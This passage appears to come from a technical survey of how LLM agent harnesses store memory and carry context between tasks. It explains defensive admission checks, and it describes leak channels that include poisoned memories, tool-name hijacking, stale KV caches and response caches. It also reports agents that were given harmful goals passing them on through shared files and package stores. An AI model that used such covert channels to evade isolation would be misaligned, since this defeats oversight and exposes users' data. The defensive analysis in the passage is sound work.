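*c*ₜ = *g*(*F*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋ₖ, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *F*ₜ stands for the files at step *t*, the *a*s are the most recent *k* actions (ten in practice), and *g* is the function that assembles the prompt. To read a long document, the agent sends a question to a separate model call, which returns only the answer. Yu and colleagues argue that the prompt stays bounded because *k* is fixed. That holds only if *g* also limits how much it takes from the files, since the files keep growing.

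They tested this by asking agents to read 80 papers, summarise each one and rate its relevance. The table shows the average number of summaries per agent that drew on the paper's content.

| Model | State in files | Compressed history instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 3.2 |

The difference is large, but the task suits files because each paper is a separate job, so a list of finished papers contains most of what the agent has to remember. The score counts summaries without measuring their quality. The smallest model was still unreliable with files, since its worst run covered only 15 papers.

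An agent can also fail to open the right file. The harness can reduce this risk by choosing the material itself, as in Kashmira and colleagues' ContextRender. It stores every tool result in full and, once the history no longer fits the budget, scores each result before every model call:

*U* = e^(−0.3*a*) + (1 − e^(−0.2*c*)) + *s*.

Here *a* is the number of turns since the tool returned the result, *s* measures how closely the result's text resembles the task and the latest messages, and *c* counts how often later steps have reused distinctive values from the result, such as an order number. A value that appears in several results counts for less. At turn 18 of the dinner task, the contact list is ten turns old, so its age contributes only e^−3, or 0.05. A reuse count of five would add 0.63.

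The software credits the contact list because the agent has used Troy's address, and it returns the whole list, which also contains Nancy's. This is partly luck, because the matching rules ignore ordinary names and words but recognise Troy's address by its underscore.

On AppWorld, with a budget of 6,000 tokens, counting reuse raised the share of needed results that were present from 62 to 87 per cent. For results more than 25 turns old, the share rose from 23 to 69 per cent. Task success rose by less, from 72.6 to 75.6 per cent. ContextRender did better than keeping the full history in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and slightly worse in the other two.

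Kashmira and colleagues also report costs 10 to 32 per cent lower than with the full history, but they assume that every method gets as large a share of its input from the cache as the full history does. ContextRender can change the selection before each call, so the start of the prompt may no longer match the cache. The real saving is therefore probably smaller and could disappear.

### Putting removed text back

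All of these methods are safer if the harness keeps a complete trace, because text removed from the prompt is still stored. In the earlier example of storage by content hash, Monday's prompt after compaction held only the standing instructions (a1) and a summary (h6). If the summary omits the test-ledger rule (b7), the harness can send a1, b7 and h6, so the model gets the finance team's exact words again.

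For longer material, the harness can leave a placeholder that says what it removed, for example "ledger rows for customer one, fetched Monday 10:14, stored as e2", and give the agent a tool that fetches text by its address. The placeholder should be specific, because an agent that reads only "[result removed]" has little reason to look for a particular transaction there. Summarizing may remove a rule and leave no sign that it is missing, so the harness should restore user constraints automatically rather than wait for the agent to ask for them.

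The harness should fetch the text from the current session's history, without giving the agent access to the audit store. It should log each time it restores text, as it does for any other addition to the prompt, so that a reviewer can tell that the model had the ledger rows at steps 2 and 60 but not in between. Adding the text at the end of the prompt keeps the earlier part in the cache.

Restored text shows what a tool returned at the time, so it may be out of date. If the agent retrieves Monday's 10:14 ledger rows at four that afternoon, they may be missing a refund that arrived in between. The stored rows show what the agent knew that morning, but it should query the ledger again before reporting a balance. Restoring an instruction also doesn't undo what the agent did without it. In the inbox experiment, the harness could have restored "don't act until I tell you to" to the prompt word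 for word, but that wouldn't have brought back the emails.

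## Deciding which old records may enter a new task

The refund report task starts on Tuesday morning with no history. Any information about Monday's work has to come from storage, and the harness can add all of it to the prompt, selected parts, or nothing. Adding nothing keeps customer one's data out, but then the agent has to rediscover how the ledger works for every refund report.

### What agents gain from past runs

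*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for agents that browse websites and repair software. After each task, a language model reads the run and judges whether the agent succeeded. It then writes a few lessons, drawing strategies from runs it judged successful and warnings from the rest. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. When a new task arrives, the software searches for similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's standing instructions. The memory starts empty, and the agent never learns the official verdict on any task.

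| Benchmark and model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 | 19.8 |

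WebArena tests agents on simulated websites, and SWE-bench Verified tests them on real bugs in software projects. On WebArena, the agents saved more steps on tasks they completed than on tasks they failed, so the savings didn't come simply from giving up sooner. Memory also helped on a third benchmark, Mind2Web, but no agent there got more than 5.1 per cent of whole tasks right.

A newer paper, *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger gain from memory. It tested coding agents on tasks linked to earlier work in the same project. Its software chooses the relevant rule files, past records and documentation once per project, fixes the version of each, and places them in the project's folder. Agents resolved 64.6 per cent of the tasks with this memory and 44.4 per cent without any. The best system that searched its memory afresh for every task reached 59.6 per cent. The benchmark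 favours memory because its tasks come with relevant earlier work. A shop that handles refunds every day would also have relevant earlier work to draw on.

### Copied mistakes and outdated facts

Ouyang and colleagues also tested two older ways of reusing past runs, and these sometimes did worse than no memory. Synapse, which puts whole past runs in the prompt, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on SWE-bench Verified from 54.0 to 53.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. AWM extracts routines from successful runs. On WebArena tasks that involve several websites, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success from 10.3 to 3.4 per cent, but that is a drop from three solved tasks to one.

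When AWM also learned from failed runs, its success rate on shopping tasks fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent, while ReasoningBank's rose from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent. AWM treats what it stores as a routine to follow, whereas ReasoningBank can store the same failure as a warning. The results suggest that a harness should check whether a run failed before offering it as an example, though AWM's drop amounts to about four tasks and doesn't prove that the agents copied a particular mistake.

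That label is often wrong. The model that judged ReasoningBank's runs agreed with the official verdict only 72.7 per cent of the time. The final results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, so general advice seems to tolerate some wrong labels. A specific instruction, such as which ledger to use, tolerates fewer.

Mistakes can also remain after the record that introduced them is removed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents that wrote new skills from runs that had used old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all.

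A correct fact can go out of date. In another test from *Memorix*, agents wrote code for a specific version of Matplotlib, a charting library, or Torch, a neural network library. The table shows how often the code passed.

| Documentation the agent received | Matplotlib | Torch |
|---|---|---|
| The required version | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Other versions only | 52.7% | 37.8% |

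From these figures one can estimate how reliable a search has to be before it is worth using. Suppose it supplies the wrong version in a share *p* of tasks and the right version in the rest. For Torch, the search does no better than having no documentation when

75.6 × (1 − *p*) + 37.8 × *p* = 71.1,

which gives *p* = 4.5/37.8, or about 12 per cent. For Matplotlib the same calculation gives about 55 per cent. Whether unchecked documentation is better than none therefore depends heavily on how much the library has changed. The shop can't know in advance which of its own stored facts resemble Torch.

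### Notes that lose their limits

A note can be true and current and still mislead the agent about what it may do. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool that reports a free slot. The report is good evidence that the slot is free, but it doesn't show that the user wants to book it. The paper uses the term "authority collapse" for what happens when software stores a claim without the limits that came with its source.

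The study used 350 pairs of conversations built from 50 customer-service histories. In one version of each pair, the user states a claim directly. In the other, the same claim comes from a tool result, an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never accepts it. The rest of the conversation is identical. Seven models then turned the conversations into notes using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from memory products such as Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta.

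In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, though a single such note in 350 cases was enough to count. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the disputed claims. On average, the notes gave the claim too much authority in 17.8 per cent of cases, kept it with its limits in 8.2 per cent and left it out in 74.0 per cent. When a disputed claim was stored, it therefore lost its limits about two times in three (17.8 out of 26.0).

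The rates ranged from zero to 44.3 per cent, the highest coming from Letta's instructions used with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhan and colleagues ran the adapted instructions in a common program and used another model to judge the notes, so the rates don't measure the products themselves. When the models had to store the disputed claim, they upgraded it in 55.8 per cent of cases. This fell to 9.9 per cent when they were also instructed to preserve the source and any doubt.

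The next experiment measured what happens when an agent uses such a note. Seven models received a stored claim and a task that depended on it. An action was permitted if the user had stated the claim and forbidden if the user had never endorsed it.

| What the model received | Forbidden actions carried out | Permitted actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
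| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source described, and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without a source, the models acted equally often in both situations because nothing in the note distinguished the two. The general warning made them act half as often in both. Describing the source in words helped them tell the situations apart, but they still carried out 40.5 per cent of the forbidden actions. The labels worked much better, though not with every model. GPT-5.4 mini still carried out 33.1 per cent of the forbidden actions when given only the claim and a label.

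Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system in which a model predicted the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and permitted actions stayed about the same, at 139 and 140. In the 70 pairs held out for testing, forbidden actions fell from 10 to none, though a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent could still produce no failures in a sample that small. The labels were also fairly easy to predict, since they followed from whether the user, the assistant or a tool had supplied the claim.

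That scheme would not have caught Monday's note. The finance team is a user of the agent, so "refund work uses the test ledger" would correctly receive the highest label. The note kept its author's identity but lost the job the rule applied to and the date the rule ended. A harness needs to keep all three.

### What filters miss

A harness could instead scan each note for problems before admitting it, but this may fail, as the paired online discussions described in the first section show. Wang and colleagues ran 200 pairs and scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual limit. Summaries of discussions with a hostile first responder averaged 0.085, and all were below the limit, so a scan using it would have admitted every one. Later replies in the hostile versions still scored 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive versions.

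Some of that difference may have come from the message each agent was answering. When the agents received only the summary, the difference was 0.097 instead of 0.140. Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the 0.140 difference only to 0.086, whereas cleaning the messages before summarising them reduced it to below 0.001.

Each of these discussions was simulated within a single conversation, so they don't show how often such an influence would reach a new task. The strength of the influence also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap before any cleaning was 0.015, about a tenth of the gap with GPT-4o mini. It is safer to check the original messages, since a summary may omit what made them a problem.

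### An admission procedure

Ding and colleagues propose six questions for any stored item: what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for which tasks, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether people can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. A harness can turn most of these into checks. The read function *R* from the first section then returns something only if the agent asks for it and the answer passes every check.

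```
context = standing instructions + the new request

for each query the agent makes:
    for each passage in search(store, query):
        owner:    may this user see it, and does it
                  concern no other customer?
        scope:    did its source mean it for this kind of task?
        source:   can its source justify this use?
        age:      is its end date still ahead?
        validity: does it still match the live system?

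        if every answer is yes:
            add the shortest part that answers the query,
            with its source and date
        else:
            refuse it

        log the query, passage, version, decision and reason
```

A missing answer counts as a no. The first four checks compare labels, so ordinary code can run them and refuse customer one's emails without a model having to read the emails. The validity check comes last because it usually needs a call to another system.

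The source check depends on how the record will be used. A query result is a good enough source for the ledger's format, but not for a decision to pay somebody. The same checks apply to memories that an attacker has planted. Lin and colleagues describe how these can steer an agent long after the session that stored them has ended.

The owner check should be strict. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) pooled 763 stored logins from the 99 users of AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. For 84.7 per cent of the apps that a task required, another user's login was among the five notes the search returned. Agents used these logins in at most 3 of 60 runs. But when memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, each of seven models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

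Stating the owner's name in each note cut misuse from 92 runs to 1, across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in the names. Naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from the login system, not from the text. The paper by So and colleagues treats this wording as a backup. Only a separate store for each user kept other people's logins out of the prompt.

The shop's case is harder because its customers aren't the agent's users. The colleague may be entitled to read customer one's file but not need it for a report on customer two. The label should therefore record whom a passage is about as well as who may read it.

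### Running it on the refund report

On Tuesday the context starts with the standing instructions and the colleague's request. The agent makes two queries.

| Query | Passage found | Decision | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ledger should this report use? | "Refund work uses the test ledger" | Refused | Scope: the source covers only the investigation of customer one |
| How does the ledger record a partial refund? | "The ledger books a partial refund as two entries" | Admitted | Concerns no customer; finance team confirmed it on Monday; ledger format unchanged |
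| How does the ledger record a partial refund? | Customer one's ledger rows, which include a partial refund | Refused | Owner: concerns another customer |

The note contains no limits, so the harness has to follow the note's provenance back to the finance team's message, which gives the scope and the end date. If Monday's harness had not recorded that link, the scope check would have been impossible and the note would still have been refused. The rule would also have failed the age check, but failing one check is enough for refusal.

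The fact about partial refunds came from the test ledger, which may differ from the live one, so the harness compares the format number stored with the fact to the live ledger's current format number. If Monday's record also gave customer one's refund as an example, the harness would leave the example out, since the first sentence is enough to answer the query.

The agent still has no basis for choosing a ledger, because the tool definition lists two and sets no default. The harness should report that it found no current rule, and the agent should ask the colleague. The harness should not add that "the test-ledger rule has expired", because that would put the rule back in the prompt. The colleague names the live ledger. The agent then finds two entries for customer two and, because of the admitted fact, reports one refund instead of two.

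The procedure covers only material that goes through the search. State on the model server or a file in a shared folder could still influence the report.

### Three ways to separate storage from exposure

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) goes further and hides stored values from the model that plans the work. For each request, this planner receives descriptions of earlier results, which give each result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. The planner writes a complete plan without seeing any stored value or tool output. Other software checks the plan, then carries it out and fetches the values as needed. If a step requires a model to read an email, a second model reads it. That model has no tools and cannot change the plan.

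Every value carries two labels, one for confidentiality, *C*, and one for trustworthiness, *I*. Information may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

A stored value may enter a new task only if its destination is cleared for information that sensitive and its source is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. When the software combines two values, the result takes the stricter sensitivity label and the stricter trust label. If a stored email contains a bank account number, the software can't use that number in a later payment, even if the plan to pay was correct, because the payment tool requires a more trustworthy source. The labels are stored with the values, so the email is treated as no more trustworthy a week later.

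Girrens and Wang tested this on tasks in which hidden instructions from one request could take effect during a later one, and the attacks succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases. SPA protects against untrusted data, but it treats what users write as trusted, and its planner receives records of earlier requests. If Monday's request included the rule "use only the test ledger", Tuesday's planner could read that rule after it had lapsed, even though the ledger rows stayed hidden.

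Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, are more concerned with whether old evidence still holds. Their system supports coding agents on tasks so long that the harness has to clear the prompt along the way. It stores each finished piece of work, such as an edit or a test result, with the state of the code at that moment, and leaves a short reference in the prompt. It also records which later work corrected or replaced it. A stored item *τ* may return to the prompt only if

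applies(*τ*) = aligned(*τ*, current code) and not superseded(*τ*, current task).

If a test failed and then passed after the agent repaired the code, a plain search might still bring back the failure, and the agent would start repairing code that works. MemTrace finds the later repair and withholds the failure. For a test result, it checks whether the test or anything it depends on has changed, because a function can stay the same while code it calls changes. If it can't confirm that a result still holds, the agent has to run the test again.

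With the Codex command-line program and one DeepSeek model, MemTrace raised success by 21.2 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 4.4 points on SWE-EVO, two benchmarks of long programming tasks. Those gains correspond to about 24 of 113 tasks and 2 of 46. They were measured within single tasks, but the validity check would work the same way on records carried from one task to another. It might not catch Monday's rule, because ending an investigation changes no code, so the rule would stay valid until someone recorded its replacement.

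A simpler option is for people to maintain the memory themselves. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a store of project knowledge kept under version control, like the code. It lists where to start, which commands to run, what must not change and why the team made certain decisions. Agents look up what they need, and the store excludes secrets and raw logs. Koch and Wellbrock tried their whole method on one project of about 500 lines of code, but did not measure the memory's benefits separately.

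| Design | What the model sees at first | What has to happen before the rest enters | Monday's test-ledger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Earlier requests and descriptions of results | The plan asks for a value, and its labels permit the use; the planner never sees it | Could reach the planner through Monday's request |
| MemTrace | Short references to past work | Software confirms that the evidence still holds | Stays out only if a later record replaces it |
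| Curated memory | Whatever the agent looks up | A person has approved the entry | Stays out unless somebody adds it |

A curated file suits the shop's fact about partial refunds, because that fact rarely changes and every refund job can use it. Somebody still has to delete the fact when the ledger changes. *Memorix* automates part of this by marking a selection as stale when one of its sources gets a new version. The individual refund records change too often for a curated file, so checking them against the live ledger is more useful.

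### What the checks cost

Strict checks can block much ordinary work. When Girrens and Wang switched on SPA's flow rules, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. Most of the loss came from plans that passed outside information to tools with higher requirements, as legitimate work often must. Finding old results was a smaller problem. The agent retrieved an available result in 89.9 per cent of cases with the rules and 95.4 per cent without them.

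Cruder rules can prevent even more permitted actions. Zhan and colleagues tried giving every note the lowest authority of anything in the conversation it came from. This cut forbidden actions to 5.1 per cent, but permitted actions also fell to 5.1 per cent. Even naming owners led each model in So and colleagues' tests to complete three to five fewer tasks when the memories were correct.

An agent that has to ask for old material may also fail to find it. In the *Memorix* study, the best of three search systems delivered 79 per cent of the shared memory to all the related tasks on the first attempt, and the others delivered 58 and 63 per cent. Between 8 and 27 per cent of the tasks needed at least one more round, and so another model call, and some tasks never received the material. An agent that does not know about the two-entry format might not ask about it. Short descriptions of what is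 available, as in SPA, can reduce this problem.

Wrong refusals do the most damage where the check requires judgement. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents projects in which users requested steps out of order, cancelled some and repeated others. One large model handled 38 per cent of the projects without error from the conversation alone and 55 per cent with an accurate checklist. It handled 84 per cent when software specified what to do at each turn, and 98 per cent when software also blocked forbidden steps.

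On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when to act, showing the record worked at least as well as either kind of control. Enforcing the software's judgement made a smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone. These experiments concern progress within one task, but they suggest that software can firmly refuse an old passage because of its owner, end date or version, since these have definite answers. Relevance is a matter of opinion, so when software refuses a passage as irrelevant, the agent should be able to ask again or refer the refusal to a person.

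A wrong decision also does more harm with some records than with others. The agent can look up the fact about partial refunds in the ledger's documentation if the harness wrongly leaves it out, but customer two gets a false report if the harness wrongly lets in the test-ledger rule.

### What current products load by default

Most coding agents admit some old material without any query. Zhang and colleagues write in *Memorix* that the harness loads rule files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in full before the first model call, along with any files they import. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder. The harness loads only the names and descriptions of skills, which are stored instructions for particular jobs, and the agent requests the full text when it needs it. Other files enter the context only when the agent opens them. Skills come closest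 to the admission procedure, but this arrangement doesn't check their age or scope.

Products differ in which instruction files they load. *Memorix* tested them on nine tasks that each depended on one rule, and ran each task four times. Claude Code followed a rule about file headers in all four runs when the instruction file was named CLAUDE.md, but in none when it was named AGENTS.md. Aider, another coding agent, followed the rule when told to read the file, but didn't load the file by itself. In a task where one rule was written as having the highest priority, no product gave it that priority. A sentence such as "ignore older instructions" is therefore a weak substitute for removing them.

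Users of these agents control which rules load mainly through files. They can stop a rule from loading by deleting it, moving it into the subfolder where it applies, or turning it into a skill. If someone had saved the test-ledger rule in CLAUDE.md on Monday, Claude Code would have loaded it for every later job in that project, including jobs unrelated to refunds.

Chat assistants can also draw on saved notes and earlier conversations, and their settings vary by product and change often. A user should find out whether switching memory off stops the assistant from reading old material, storing new material, or both, and whether it deletes what is already stored. One test is to mention a harmless preference, such as a favourite typeface, and then ask for a document design in a new conversation, once with memory on and once with it off. A missing typeface proves little, because the search may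 not have selected it. A company that runs its own harness can find out for certain whether old material was included by reading the first saved request of a new task.

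## Finding and closing hidden channels between tasks

The first saved request shows what the harness put into the prompt, but leftovers from one task can affect the next without entering the prompt. Suppose the shop has adopted the admission procedure. On Tuesday the harness refuses Monday's note, the colleague names the live ledger, and the agent queries it. The result is empty, so the agent again reports that customer two has received no refund. This time the cause is a settings file in which the agent wrote "ledger = test" on Monday so that its scripts would use the right database. The ledger software gives that file priority over the agent's request. Tuesday's trace contains a query to the live ledger and an empty result, so a reviewer would probably blame the ledger.

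### Where tasks can meet

At least six kinds of leftover state can connect two tasks like this. In the table, "normal trace" means standard spans plus the arguments and results of tool calls.

| Channel | How Monday could affect Tuesday | What a normal trace shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled memory store | A search returns customer one's records | The search and its result, if the agent searched through a tool | Who owned each record, and whether an access filter ran |
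| Leftover files | A settings file still selects the test ledger | Any file the agent opened itself | Who wrote the file, and files that other programs read |
| Tool registry | The name "query_ledger" still leads to a test version | A successful call to "query_ledger" | Which code ran under that name |
| Package and response caches | A changed library or an old answer is still in use | The call and its result | Whether the result came from a cache, and whose request produced it |
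| Live credentials | A browser or tool is still logged in as Monday's user | A successful call | Whose account made it |
| Model server's KV cache | The server still holds a branch that the harness abandoned | The request that the harness sent | Anything the server added to it |

A pooled memory store retrieves the records that most closely resemble the query, whether or not the requester is allowed to see them. In an example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a customer-support agent retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. In its experiments with synthetic users, separate stores, a filter on each record's owner, and an ownership check on the returned text could each block the leak on their own.

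The filter has to cover every route to the data. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that the memory system AgentMemory failed its test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, a shared search function in AgentMemory left out the filter for the agent.

A complete filter still fails if the owner label is wrong. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents such a bug in its own memory software. A user, Alice, writes that she is meeting Mallory at three o'clock. The software extracts a fact from her message and stores it with an empty owner field, which in that system lets everybody read it. The developers fixed the leak with one line of code that copies the owner from the message to the fact. They found the bug before it affected any outside user.

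Leaks of this kind can change an agent's work without exposing anything private. In one case built by Yang and colleagues, a user of a shared Slack workspace agrees with the agent that the "general" channel is for official announcements. Later, another user asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That channel is "general", but the agent posts in "random" and reaches half as many people. In another case, the agent leaves messages with links out of a count with one user's approval, then also leaves them out of a later user's ranking.

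Errors like these are seldom obvious. On one of the two hospital databases that Yang and colleagues used, 98 per cent of the failures caused by contamination were confident wrong answers. On the other, which has a more complex structure, 59 per cent were wrong answers and the rest were missing answers, which somebody would at least have noticed.

Turning off an agent's memory doesn't close the other channels. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files. Shared package stores can also carry messages, as supposedly isolated agents showed in OpenAI's July 2026 test.

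A response cache saves the answer to a request so that software need not compute it again. If the cache looks up answers by the text of the request alone, "Has this customer received a refund?" may return the answer saved for an earlier customer. Faults below the application level can have a similar effect. The blog post *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a ChatGPT incident from 2023. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response stayed on a reusable database connection, and the next request to use that connection received it. According to the post, names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards leaked between users for nine hours, although the application's own code was correct.

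Credentials can persist as a stored password or as an open session. Stored logins, which So and colleagues studied, at least leave text for a reviewer to find. An open session may leave no such text, because the browser sends its login cookie automatically. The access log of the ledger or website is then the best place to check which account the agent used.

### Contamination through tool names

An agent calls a tool by name, and a registry in the harness maps the name to code. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* gives the example of an agent that registers a tool called "normalize_data", which writes dates as year, month, day. A second agent calls "normalize_data" expecting month, day, year. It gets the first agent's version, and the log records a successful call.

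Wang's paper separates three mechanisms. Name binding connects a name to code. Event triggering runs the code when something else happens, such as an error. Propagation carries the effect to other agents or sessions. In an experiment with two models, Wang switched each mechanism on and off while planting false facts, preferences and instructions. The planted content affected no runs without name binding, but with name binding alone it affected 95 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's runs and 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's.

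The zero is less informative than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges, removing name binding also removed the route by which the planted content entered. Each rate is also based on about 20 runs. The other two mechanisms added little, and switching on propagation lowered Gemini's rate from 95 to 70 per cent.

Wang also found that standard logs contained 25 per cent of the relevant state and enhanced logs 75 per cent. These figures don't measure how well real logs perform, because Wang chose in advance which events each kind of log would include. Logging changes to the registry is still sensible, since a record of tool calls can't show that the code behind a name has changed.

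The tests of persistence and remedies used even smaller samples. Planted preferences and instructions still affected Llama in all ten runs after ten turns of unrelated conversation, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent. Wang compared seven ways of handling leftover state, including doing nothing, with nine trials each, which is too few to rank them. A hard reset reduced the measured change in behaviour by a third, and the best-performing method reduced it by nearly half. A complete reset should remove the whole effect, so either this one left something behind or part of the measured change was ordinary variation between runs.

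Wang has also withdrawn several earlier significance tests, in one case because the saved data doesn't reproduce the result. In one scenario, a malicious plugin for the agent program AutoGPT survives a restart. Wang built this scenario from documented features and did not run it. The study gives good reason to check tool registries, but little idea of how often they cause problems in practice.

### A rejected branch that stays in the cache

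The model server's KV cache is the hardest channel to see, because even a complete copy of the request doesn't contain what it adds. The experiment behind the 25 of 63 cases mentioned earlier comes from Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. Their agent has to send a confidential summary to the recipient named in its standing instructions, "finance-desk". The run goes as follows:

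1. The server processes the standing instructions and the task, and keeps the resulting values in its cache.
2. The agent explores a branch in which it reads that the recipient is "red-canary". The server adds this text to the cache.
3. The application rejects the branch and deletes it from the transcript, but keeps using the same cache.
4. The application sends one new message, which tells the agent to choose the recipient and deliver the summary. The server processes it as a continuation of everything in the cache.

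At the last step the model still attends to "red-canary", even though the transcript contains no trace of it. To show that the cache was responsible, Zhang and Yang compared this run with three others.

| Run | What the cache already holds | What the model receives at the decision | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | Instructions, task and rejected branch | The final message | 25 of 63 |
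| Rebuilt cache | Instructions and task | The same final message | 0 of 63 |
| Cold start | Nothing | Instructions, task and final message | 0 of 63 |
| Branch left in the text | Nothing | Instructions, task, branch and final message | 25 of 63 |

Zhang and Yang checked in every case that the first two runs receive identical tokens at the decision step. Only the cached state differs, so the cache must have caused the different outcomes. The stale cache also had the same effect as the visible text in all 63 cases, so the application's deletion of the text did not change the outcome.

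The rejected branch makes the stale cache longer, and the extra length alone might have changed the model's choice. Zhang and Yang therefore replaced only the tokens for "red-canary" with the same number of neutral ones and left every other position unchanged. Wrong deliveries fell from 25 to zero. Even without a command, a plain statement of the recipient was enough in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for an explicit order to override earlier defaults.

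The 63 cases combine seven open-weight models, three sources for the misleading text (a document, a tool result or a user's message) and three wordings. All seven models are fairly small, with at most 36 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B never did. The total of 25 out of 63 depends heavily on which models Zhang and Yang included, so it is not an estimate of how often agents make this mistake.

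The effect also occurs in other kinds of decisions and above temperature zero. When Zhang and Yang extended the test to payments, emails, file deletion and credential uploads, the stale cache changed the decision in 128 of 180 cases on the four susceptible models. With Phi-3.5-mini at temperature 0.7, the stale cache changed the decision in 178 of 180 samples, while the rebuilt cache changed it in none.

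A framework's rollback function doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Yang used LangGraph to return to the step before the decision, and confirmed that its saved state no longer contained the branch. The models still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases, because LangGraph restores the transcript but doesn't guarantee anything about the model server's state. Zhang and Yang also repeated their original test on the same five models with an added instruction to ignore rejected content. Wrong deliveries fell from 25 to 14 of 45, but the instruction had no effect on GLM-4-9B. The cached text has no label marking it as rejected, so the model has little basis for identifying what to ignore.

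### When prefix caching is safe

Ordinary prefix caching doesn't have this fault. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, look up cached values by the exact tokens of the incoming request, starting from the first. After the rollback, a request in the ordinary form would contain the instructions, the task and the final message. The server would reuse the cached values for the instructions and the task, and compute the final message afresh. Values from the rejected branch might still be in memory, but nothing in the new request would match them.

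This depends on the application sending the whole conversation each time, as Codex does, and on a match covering every token from the beginning. The match must include the earlier tokens because the cached values for a passage also depend on the text before it. Lin and colleagues cite work on a system that reused cached reasoning in new settings. The model sometimes made different decisions than when it processed the same visible text from scratch, because the cached version carried information from the context in which the server computed it.

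The risk arises when an application keeps a cache object or session handle and sends only the newest message. The documented method for multi-turn conversations in the popular Transformers library works this way. llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, keeps a cache for each session but compares it with the incoming request. This makes it safe unless the application saves a cache and restores it after a rollback. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. A company that rents its model can't inspect these caches, but it can test for their effects.

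### Running task B with and without task A

A direct test for hidden coupling is to run task B from a clean state, run it again after task A, and compare the results. Yang and colleagues measured contamination in essentially this way. For the shop, A is Monday's investigation and B is the refund report:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, for example a report that omits a refund in the live ledger.
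2. Save a clean starting state, including files, memory, tool registry, packages and logins.
3. Restore that state, open a new session with the model provider, and run B.
4. Restore it again, run A, end A in the normal way, and run B with exactly the same visible request.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, in random order.

Restoring before each repetition matters because B also leaves things behind. Random order matters because the provider may change the model during the test. If the shop did all the clean runs in the morning and the others in the afternoon, an update at noon could look like contamination.

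Suppose B fails in 2 of 50 runs from the clean state and in 9 of 50 runs after A. The rates are 4 and 18 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50) = 0.14 ± 0.12,

or about 2 to 26 points. The data suggest that A makes B worse, but the true effect could be slight or severe. The formula is also a little optimistic with so few failures. An exact test gives about a 5 per cent chance of a split at least this uneven if A has no effect, so the result is on the borderline. With 200 runs on each side and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 20 points.

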